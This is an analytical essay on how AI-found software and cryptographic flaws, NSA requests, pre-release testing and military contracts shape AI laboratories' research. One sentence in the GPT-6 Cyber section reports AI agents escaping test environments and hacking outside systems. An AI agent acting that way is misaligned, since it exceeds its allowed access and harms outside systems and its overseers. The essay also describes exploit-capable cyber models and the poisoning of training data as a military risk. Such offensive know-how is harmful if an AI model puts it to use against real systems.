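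The number of flaws is a further problem. Partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, roughly 250 times as many as the government disclosed in all of 2023. Most of these can be reported directly to the makers, but agencies that use similar models could find more flaws than a board that normally meets once a month can review. Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, and Jason Healey argue in *After the Flood* (Daniel 2026) that the expected increase requires changes to how the United States retains flaws for offensive use.

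Disclosure alone also achieves less than it once did. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Mythos Has Uncovered More Than 10K Vulnerabilities* quotes Anthropic's finding that progress now depends on how quickly people can "verify, disclose, and patch" the flaws. An attacker could exploit a reported flaw before the software's maintainer deals with it.

### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

The public learned of the cryptographic weaknesses in a confusing order. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic described a theoretical attack on two of NIST's post-quantum standards, newer encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers said the attack was not practical. Two days later, the NSA told the operators of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption.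 The agency explained that AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI clarified in a joint statement that the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning were different from those in Anthropic's published attack and do not affect the post-quantum standards. Until then, the obvious inference was that the NSA meant the published attack, and *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the two. That would have made the advice odd, since the agency was urging people to adopt the standards that Anthropic had just made look slightly weaker.

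Officials also sent mixed signals about the danger. In its advisory, the NSA described "a significant threat", but on the same day it said jointly with CISA and the White House cyber office that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for a faster move. Bitcoin, which relies on cryptography, plunged. "Bank accounts are not being drained," a US official told Caputo and colleagues that Saturday.

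The companies withheld the names of the affected algorithms, their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government revealed whether the flaws weaken the affected standards or break them completely.

Filippo Valsorda, the cryptographer who had checked the origin of the NIST curves in October, inferred from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, including both the NIST curve P-256 and its main rival, Curve25519. On December 7 the New York Times reported that the discoveries involved "a serious mathematical attack" on elliptic curve cryptography, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026). One of the newspaper's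 sources thought that only a weaker version was affected. If Valsorda is right, the curves have a weakness unrelated to the seeds that once drew suspicion.

The Times also gave the best available dates, reporting that Anthropic found the weakness in October and OpenAI largely replicated it in November. The public warning therefore came 32 to 62 days after Anthropic's discovery and no more than about a month after OpenAI's. It is unclear from the word "replicated" whether OpenAI already knew there was something to look for. The companies said only that they had found the weaknesses separately.

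### Who could have benefited before the warning

The interval matters more for elliptic curves than for most software flaws because new encryption cannot protect messages that have already been recorded. When a browser connects to a bank, each computer chooses a secret number and sends the other a public value calculated from it. Each then combines its own secret with the other's public value, and both arrive at the same key. An eavesdropper sees the public values but cannot, in practice, calculate the secrets from them. A mathematical attack makes that calculation practical, and it works just as well on a recording made ten years ago.

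The NSA is the most obvious possible beneficiary. It breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, and its declassified surveillance rules let it keep encrypted messages for as long as they are useful for code-breaking. If the laboratories gave it the full method, it could have tried the method on its archives. Britain may have had a similar opportunity. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of Britain's electronic spying agency, GCHQ. The date of that briefing and the amount of detail it included are not public.

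Rival states could have benefited only by finding or stealing the method. US officials told the Times they feared China could use enormous computing resources to find the weakness, then decrypt data it had stolen over roughly the past 15 years. OpenAI's result came about a month after Anthropic's, which suggests that the lead over another capable laboratory may be short. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, confirmed that his company had been briefed, so some private companies knew more than their customers did.

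There is no public evidence that anyone has used these weaknesses to read a message or attack a system. The lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for a worm like WannaCry, because decrypting a recording leaves no trace on the victim's computer. Ollie Whitehouse, the British centre's chief technical officer, said cybercriminals could not currently carry out the attack and that it would "continue to be the domain of national security". If he is right, the attack is too difficult or expensive for anyone but a state, which lowers the risk to ordinary people but makes the attack more attractive to spy agencies.

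The public warning is evidence that the US government put defence first, at least in part. An agency that wanted to exploit the weakness for years would not normally warn its targets, within two months of learning of it, to change their encryption. The NSA kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for more than five years. However, the government could still decrypt its archives after warning the public, and many targets will be slow to act. The government has moved the deadline for federal agencies to complete the change from 2035 to 2030, while Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Anyone who has the method could use it against slower organisations for years.

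### The NSA's request to pause research

The NSA also reportedly influenced the laboratories' later research. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reprints a Reuters report in which two anonymous sources said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. The Times reported a narrower request, that OpenAI and Anthropic limit the research to small teams working closely with the agency.

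According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown the companies proposed rules that go further. Researchers would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. The NSA is also considering whether to require "a first look" at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

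By December 8, the NSA was disputing the reports and saying that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The reports and the reply may both be accurate, because an agency can ask for a pause in one field without slowing AI as a whole.

If the reports are right, this is the clearest known case of an intelligence agency changing a laboratory's civilian research. So far the research has been paused, not turned towards weapons. A pause keeps dangerous results away from criminals and foreign spies and gives defenders time to act. But having small teams work closely with the NSA would come much closer to steering the research, because the agency could influence which weaknesses the teams looked for and decide who learned of the results.

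Sam Altman defended the government's role, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying it was right for the government to decide "who sees what when". The security expert Christopher Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies can do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." The laboratories' joint statement is closer to Soghoian's position, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

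The harm from a pause depends on how far ahead the American laboratories are. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. On those figures the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead, although a general lead in AI may not translate into the same lead in cryptography. Foreign researchers would be affected more personally, because the government could forbid some of them to read their own work after classifying it.

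The companies may find it hard to refuse the NSA's requests even without a binding rule. One US official told the Times that the NSA thinks it lacks the legal power to impose restrictions. But the agency is part of the Pentagon, which is a customer of OpenAI and Google and has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

### Pre-release testing and the NSA

Through the voluntary pre-release assessments under the June 2026 executive order, the government could learn of flaws before a laboratory has anything to report. In *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in August that the NSA was taking a key role in the programme, and that the agency's deputy director wanted access to "all" models but would not say which companies were participating.

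The state has good reasons to test these models. Schneier and Lie (2026) argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that a company's private judgement should not be the only control on technology that can find thousands of exploitable flaws. Few testers know as much as the NSA about how skilled attackers work. The agency can also try a model on classified networks, which an academic or a foreign institute could not.

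The best public example is the red-team test that used Mythos on classified systems. Senator Mark Warner made it sound like a break-in from outside, but a US official disputed that account. The testers presumably gave the model access to the networks, since classified networks are normally cut off from the internet. Finding a flaw from inside a network is easier than breaking in, and it does not show that the model could turn every flaw into a working attack. The test was still valuable because the government learned where its most sensitive systems were weak and had good reason to repair them.

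The NSA's interests are less clear when it tests a model on other people's software. Testing whether a model can discover zero-days requires running it on real programs, and a successful test produces a list of real zero-days. A purely defensive tester would report them all to the software's makers, but an agency that also breaks into foreign networks has a reason to keep the most useful ones secret, since a foreign ministry may use the same programs. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process should apply because government staff made the discoveries, but the public could not tell whether the NSA had submitted them all.

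The NSA would also learn which models are best at attack, weeks before they go on sale. That could help it choose what to buy or ask for. A laboratory that wants the agency as a customer, or fears a bad assessment, might pay more attention to the skills the agency tests.

Other arrangements could keep much of the NSA's expertise while limiting this conflict. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, could run the models and ask the NSA to design some of the tests. Testers could also use practice networks, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. These are somewhat less realistic, but tests on them would not reveal flaws in real organisations' systems. If tests on real software found a flaw, a fixed deadline for telling the maker would remove most of the NSA's opportunity to keep it secret.

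The June order also creates a defensive channel, an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" that involves industry, according to Stassis (2026) in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*. Experts told Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, that the government's promises for its clearinghouse programme, Gold Eagle, were overblown, though it could help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. How the clearinghouse affects the offensive use of flaws depends on who can read the reports before the flaws are fixed.

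### China's 48-hour rule

In China, regulations that took effect on September 1, 2021 require companies that make network products to report a vulnerability in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. Foreign companies that do business in China must also comply. The regulations forbid people to share undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker, and restrict publication before a fix is available.

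The government soon showed that it expected early notice. In late 2021, an engineer at the Chinese technology company Alibaba found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a program that many websites used. Alibaba told the American foundation that maintained the program, as security researchers normally do. The ministry then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to it.

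Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced the path of the mandatory reports in their 2023 study *Sleight of Hand*, written for the Atlantic Council, a research institute in Washington. They found that the ministry shares the reports with China's national computer emergency response team, which shares vulnerability information with partners including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, the country's main civilian spy agency. Two other partners, the security company Beijing Topsec and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, have past links to military hacking. The ministry's reporting form asks for details of how to trigger the flaw, which would save an attacker considerable work.

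The Ministry of State Security also collects flaws through a database it runs. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 companies that report to the database, with combined quotas of at least 1,955 flaws a year. These companies volunteer in return for status and business advantages, so the spy agency would receive many flaws even without the 2021 rule.

The study shows that China's hackers have access to the reports, but it does not trace a particular flaw from a company's report to an attack. Microsoft came closer to linking the two in 2022, when it suggested that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese groups' increased use of zero-days. The timing fits, but those groups were also becoming more skilled, and researchers were getting better at detecting zero-day attacks.

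The 48-hour duty covers a company's own products, so it would not clearly apply to a Chinese AI laboratory whose model found a flaw in someone else's software. It also would not clearly cover a weakness in the mathematics of encryption, which is nobody's product. The ban on sharing undisclosed flaws abroad could still stop the laboratory from warning other foreign organisations that use the software.

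American companies have no comparable general duty, and the Vulnerabilities Equities Process at least gives departments with no spying role a vote. The NSA's proposed "first look" would narrow the difference for cryptography. In one respect it would go further than the Chinese rule, because the first notice would go directly to a spy agency rather than through an industry ministry.

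## Whether laboratories with state contracts keep building broadly useful systems

The main reason to expect laboratories with state contracts to keep building broadly useful systems is that most of their customers are civilians. Much of the evidence supports this argument, but it doesn't rule out the state getting early access to results. For example, the NSA could see a laboratory's code-breaking results first without changing what the laboratory builds for everyone else.

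### The four premises

The argument combines four claims, which different people make for different purposes.

1. Civilian customers pay far more than the state does. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, make this point about Chinese facial-recognition companies, which can reuse what they gain from police work in "much larger commercial markets".
2. One general model serves more tasks than many special ones. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) takes this view even of security work. It recommends the general model, with looser safeguards for vetted users, over a special cyber version for most defenders.
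3. Staff and customers punish militarisation. Google's employees did so in 2018 with their protests against Project Maven.
4. State work improves civilian products. Supporters of defence research point to jet engines, radar, GPS and the internet, according to Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*

To see how strong the incentive could be, suppose a laboratory earns $50 billion a year from civilians and $100 million from the military. An improvement that raises civilian income by one percent is worth $500 million a year, while one that only the military wants is worth $100 million even if it doubles the military contract. A laboratory with a limited number of researchers should choose the civilian improvement. If the fourth premise is also true, the military contract may even help it do so.

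### What the revenue comparison leaves out

The invented figures are close to OpenAI's real ones. Its 2025 Pentagon contract is worth up to $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, so the contract could provide about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue. The $2 million that the Pentagon had committed by March 2026 is about 0.004 percent.

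However, the Pentagon has made further agreements with OpenAI since the 2025 contract, for classified networks, and their value is not public. Prototype contracts can also lead to much larger purchases. To reach five percent of OpenAI's current revenue, government work would have to bring in $2.5 billion a year, 25 times the 2025 contract's maximum. That would be a big increase for OpenAI, but only about three percent of what the US government spent on defence research in 2016, which Moretti and colleagues put at $78.1 billion.

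The comparison also leaves out the revenue a laboratory could lose through government action against it. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures against it, including the supply-chain risk designation, could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be 20 times the most that a contract like OpenAI's could pay in a year. A laboratory can easily give up the contract's revenue, but turning the contract down is harder if it expects to lose other customers as well.

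Regulation also gives the state influence that does not appear in revenue figures. The export controls of June 2026 forced Anthropic to pull back its most advanced models, and the government now asks for up to 30 days to assess new models before release. To stay on good terms with officials who can delay its products, a laboratory might accept military work it would otherwise refuse. There is no public evidence that a laboratory has redirected its research for this reason. But if the reports are right, three laboratories paused cryptography research at the NSA's request without being paid.

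These pressures make it harder for laboratories to refuse the state, but they do not necessarily push laboratories towards narrower models. An agency can seek earlier access, or models that refuse fewer requests, without asking a laboratory to neglect its civilian products. The revenue comparison is therefore still a good reason to doubt that laboratories will abandon general-purpose research, though it does little to show that they can resist the state's other demands.

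### Pressure from staff and customers

The evidence that staff and customers punish laboratories for military work has weakened since 2018. Google has dropped the weapons pledge it made after the Maven protests and now has a Pentagon contract. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in 2026, so some still object to particular military uses. But their employers kept their contracts, and it is unclear whether the objections harmed the companies.

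In the best-documented customer reaction, the businesses that contacted Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon were worried about its exclusion from military work, not its participation. The episode was unusual, and customers in other countries may care more about what a laboratory does for American intelligence agencies.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, think that competition rewards militarisation. Institutions that decline military funding bear real costs, they argue, while less restrained competitors gain an advantage. They illustrate this with a simple model in which each institution chooses a level of restraint, *r*, from 0 for none to 1 for complete restraint. If its competitors' average restraint is *R*, the institution's payoff with the model's default values is:

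0.8(1 − *r*)*R* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*²

The first part is the advantage from taking military work while competitors hold back, the second is the reward for an ethical reputation, and the third is the cost of restraint. The institution does best by choosing *r* = (0.3 − 0.8*R*)/1.2. If every institution reasons the same way, *r* and *R* both settle at 0.15, which is close to no restraint.

The model's numbers are assumptions. If the reward for reputation were 1.2 instead of 0.3, the same calculation would give a restraint of 0.6. The disagreement is therefore about how much staff, customers and the public reward a laboratory for holding back, which Sahoo and colleagues do not measure. They propose legally protected vetoes over the use of research, so that restraint would no longer depend on whether it benefits the laboratory.

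### Whether state work displaces civilian work

Engineers who are adapting a model for the Pentagon have less time to improve it for hospitals, an effect economists call crowding out. The opposite, crowding in, happens when public money pays for equipment, training or knowledge that a company then uses in its own research.

Moretti and colleagues tested which effect is larger, using data on 26 industries in rich OECD countries over 23 years and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may give research money to industries that are already growing, which could make a simple comparison misleading. The researchers therefore took each country's total change in defence research spending and divided it among industries in fixed proportions. Wars, terrorist attacks and changes of government drive most of that change, so it has little to do with any one industry's prospects.

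Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led to a 5 to 6 percent increase in privately funded research in the same industry or firm, an effect known as crowding in. They estimate that private companies in the United States spend $85 billion more on research than they would if the government funded no defence research. They caution that other kinds of public spending, which they did not compare with defence research, might do more for innovation.

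Crowding in is reassuring about the amount of private research but shows little about its direction, which the military may still steer. Research counts as private if a company pays for it, even when an aircraft maker is designing a bomber in the hope of a later order. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) discusses work by Belenzon and Cioaca, which found that government research contracts draw in private money partly because companies hope to sell to the government later without competition.

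The 5 to 6 percent figure also cannot be applied directly to an AI laboratory. It is based on percentage increases in government funding, and a laboratory taking its first military contract starts from zero or close to it. Moretti and colleagues note that crowding out is more likely if specialised engineers are scarce, as the best AI researchers are. Critics of defence research also argue that secrecy keeps its benefits from reaching civilian companies. The average effect across industries is positive despite some secrecy, but much of the laboratories' military work is on classified networks, where this problem is worst.

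Beraja and colleagues studied companies more like AI laboratories and counted products instead of spending. They identified 7,837 facial-recognition firms in China, of which 1,095 won at least one government contract between 2013 and 2019. Police forces and other public security agencies hire these firms to analyse surveillance video, which the firms can also use to train their algorithms. The researchers called a contract "data-rich" if it came from an area with more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median, and "data-scarce" otherwise.

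They then measured how firms' software releases changed after their first public security contract, and compared the change between data-rich and data-scarce contracts. Since every firm in the comparison had won such a contract, the results do not simply reflect the advantages of winning one. The two groups had also released software at similar rates beforehand. Over three years, a data-rich contract led to 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2 percent over the level before the contract. It also led to 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9 percent.

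State work therefore spilled over into civilian products, as the fourth premise predicts, but it also tilted the firms' output slightly towards the state. In the three years after a data-scarce contract, firms added about 5.8 commercial and 5.6 government products, a government share of 49 percent. After a data-rich contract, they added about 7.7 commercial and 8.5 government products, a government share of 53 percent. These totals include growth that might have happened anyway, and the software that sorted products by customer was right only 72 percent of the time in tests, so the four-point difference is imprecise.

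The spillover worked because police cameras and shop cameras both record people's faces. An AI laboratory would find it harder to reuse classified intelligence reports, which it could not put into a public model. General know-how carries over more easily. The Chinese firms also released more software for storing and managing data after data-rich contracts, which suggests that they had learned to handle large datasets. Engineers who return from a spy agency might similarly be better at keeping a model working through a long search for flaws.

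Spillovers also weaken the reassuring argument that military needs leave civilian research alone. If state work improves civilian products, it influences what those products can do, and the larger the spillover, the weaker the argument becomes. For example, if work for the NSA made a public model better at finding flaws, both banks and attackers would welcome the improvement.

### Open and specified contracts

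The effect of a contract may depend on how precisely the state specifies what it wants. The US Air Force's programme of research awards for small businesses provides a natural test of this. In its conventional competitions, the Air Force asks for specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought it might need.

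Howell and colleagues studied 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. Three evaluators scored each application independently, and applications that scored above a cutoff won. Firms just above the cutoff are much like those just below it, so later differences between them probably result from the award. The researchers followed the firms until January 2023.

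| Later outcome | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside the programme | 11.4 percentage points more likely | No positive effect |
| Venture capital investment | 12 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Patent | 8.9 points more likely | No positive effect |
| Further awards from the same kind of programme | No effect | More likely |

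The open awards had larger effects than the conventional ones, even though they were worth about $50,000 rather than $150,000. They attracted younger firms with fewer military ties, but this does not explain the whole difference. Open awards also helped firms that had earlier applied to the conventional programme, and conventional awards led to more patenting when their topics were less specific.

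The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI laboratories resemble the open awards in that they start from commercial products and have a very broad purpose. A request for models with "minimal refusal rates" is closer to a specified award, because the military names the behaviour it wants. If the pattern holds, the broad contracts should interfere less with civilian innovation than such requests.

The comparison is limited because the typical applicant had about 20 employees. An award of $50,000 and an introduction to a military customer can change the plans of a firm that size, but would hardly affect a company with OpenAI's revenue. The findings also describe firms close to the cutoff, although Howell and colleagues obtained similar results with broader samples.

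Some firms that won open awards still did weapons work. Open awards made firms more likely to win a later defence contract, which the Air Force counts as a success. Anduril, a start-up that makes military hardware and software, received its first US government contract through an open award in 2019. It had won at least $756 million in military contracts by the end of 2023, and in 2024 the Air Force chose it as one of two companies to build a new type of drone aircraft. Anduril is exceptional and made military technology from the start, but its case shows how quickly a small award can lead to large orders.

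### General-purpose models and offensive use

Even if all four premises are true, they support a conclusion only about what laboratories build, not about how customers use it. A laboratory can spend nothing on weapons research, keep every civilian customer satisfied and still supply the model that a military uses to break into foreign networks. Anthropic says that it did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits, and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro remained good at hacking after its maker removed material about cyberattacks from its training.

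The large civilian market can make offensive use cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model costs $2 billion to develop and a version for a spy agency costs another $20 million. An agency that developed its own model would have to pay both costs. If civilian customers have already covered the $2 billion, the agency can get its version for little more than $20 million plus running costs.

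The argument therefore offers good reassurance that laboratories won't neglect medicine, education and ordinary programming to work on weapons. It offers much less reassurance about cyberattacks, because the improvements that civilian customers want are often the same ones that attackers need. A civilian business helps indirectly, since a laboratory that could survive without military income is freer to refuse particular uses, though it may not choose to.

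### OpenAI's restricted cyber models

OpenAI's specialized cybersecurity models seem to contradict the idea that one general model is enough. *OpenAI to unveil GPT-6 Cyber model* (Forlini, 2026) lists four in 2026, and OpenAI offers them only to approved customers. The table shows how their purpose changed.

| Version | Month in 2026 | Main difference from the general model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | April | Fewer refusals; can analyse programs without their source code |
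| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | May | Fewer refusals, with little intended gain in skill |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, update | June | Fewer refusals and more skill |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November | Trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within limits that researchers set |

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains that the company made GPT-5.4-Cyber by fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a narrower purpose. The model can examine compiled software, the form in which people normally receive a program, without its source code. Defenders need this skill to study malware because criminals rarely publish their source code. A spy agency could use the same skill to look for flaws in a foreign router.

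OpenAI illustrates how refusals differ between versions with a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit. The same model with the looser safeguards for vetted defenders wrote one for a practice server but refused to run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber built a tool for attacking the live address and used it to break into a test service.

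A company may hire security testers to attack its own website. The technical steps would be the same without the company's permission, so OpenAI tries to establish that permission by verifying customers' identities, approving particular uses and monitoring for misuse.

The special training has reduced the models' refusals and modestly improved their measured skill. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for GPT-5.5, which means it failed about a fifth less often.

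GPT-6 Cyber made a bigger advance, according to OpenAI's figures in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). It wrote working exploits for 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same research tools. On ExploitGym, a test of exploiting a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1 percent. These figures do not show how much the special training added, because they compare GPT-6 Cyber with models of an earlier generation, and OpenAI built it from GPT-6 Astra, which was itself a large advance.

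OpenAI has nevertheless shifted its emphasis within seven months from a model that refuses less to one trained to find exploitable flaws. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the newer model as a major leap in security research. This is real specialisation, and the resulting skills are useful for attack. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited access to a small number of customers because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen cyberattacks in the wrong hands.

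Good evidence supports a defensive explanation. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated highly serious. OpenAI reported them, and Mozilla soon began to release fixes. A company that was mainly building a weapon would have had little reason to disclose these flaws. Johnson (2026) adds in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance* that OpenAI trained the model to be more careful about what its user intended, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked outside systems.

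OpenAI says its safeguards for vetted defenders still block password theft, the use of malware, and methods for hiding in a network or staying there after a break-in. An intelligence agency would want most of these capabilities. It is not public whether any government customer has a version without these blocks.

Commercial demand could explain the specialisation without any military request. Forlini reports that OpenAI has been focusing on selling cybersecurity products to businesses and plans to spend $1 billion, five times the ceiling of its 2025 Pentagon contract, to subsidise their use by critical services. Companies such as Cisco and Intel have described how they use or hope to use its models for security. The state could also have played a role. By June, OpenAI had partnerships with seven countries and with EU institutions, and it was offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US federal and state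 offices, as Axios reported. OpenAI says that conversations with national security leaders, among others, informed its approach to access and safeguards.

OpenAI still builds general models first and has made its cyber versions from them. Most of the dozen or more other products it planned to release in late September had nothing to do with cybersecurity. The cyber models are good evidence that OpenAI now makes specialised products, but only weak evidence that it has narrowed its main research. Stronger evidence of narrowing would be a cyber model that OpenAI trained separately from the start, or a general model that became worse at civilian tasks as it got better at hacking.

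### The proposal for separate military models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, argue that it may be necessary to insulate military AI from commercial models. They are concerned mainly with surveillance and target selection. Their proposal would end the shared model on which the reassuring argument depends.

They give two main reasons:

- Commercial models learn from personal information about civilians. A military, including a hostile one, could use what the models have learned to watch or target those people.
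- Nobody can fully trace how a commercial model came to behave as it does. An enemy could plant harmful examples on websites that laboratories use for training, or influence the workers who rate a model's answers. Military buyers normally require a record of every component and stage of development.

Some people in the armed forces share the second concern. Khlaaf and colleagues quote the US Navy's chief information officer, Jane Overslaugh Rathbun, who said commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

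Government versions of commercial models, such as Claude Gov, would not remove the problem, because they start from a model that has already learned from commercial data and can inherit its hidden weaknesses. Khlaaf and colleagues also admit that a military model built from scratch could still make mistakes, and that an enemy who saw enough of its output might extract information about how the military had trained it. They therefore ask governments to assess whether such models are feasible, more accurate and better at protecting secrets.

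Separating military from civilian AI research would protect civilian research from some military influence. Military test results could not affect which version of a public model a laboratory released, and civilian customers would no longer help pay for the state's model. But the state would need a dedicated military AI research programme, which many people who worry about laboratories being redirected to military work want to avoid. The programme would have no civilian customers to keep it broadly useful, and it would compete with the laboratories for researchers.

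One objection is that matching the best general models without building on them would cost a military far more than the Pentagon's four contracts from 2025. The ceilings of those contracts add up to $800 million, less than two percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue. Another reason for doubt is that Howell and colleagues found no measurable innovation from the Air Force's narrowly specified projects, although a $150,000 award is a poor guide to a programme costing billions.

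A secret model would also be harder to improve because it would have far fewer users. Civilian customers use a general model for many kinds of work and complain when it fails, which helps the laboratory improve it. If the official tools were worse, military staff might keep using commercial ones privately. One official has complained that government systems were far slower than a private Claude subscription, though missing software tools may explain the difference better than model quality does.

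Khlaaf and colleagues give a partial answer by arguing that a narrow model can do better than a general one at a particular military task. Ukraine's small battlefield models support this, and a state could afford to build many of them separately. The argument is much harder to apply to cyber operations, because the best models for finding software flaws are large and general, and banks and hospitals need the same capability to protect themselves. Even if a state built its own hacking model in secret, the laboratories would still have to build one for their civilian customers.
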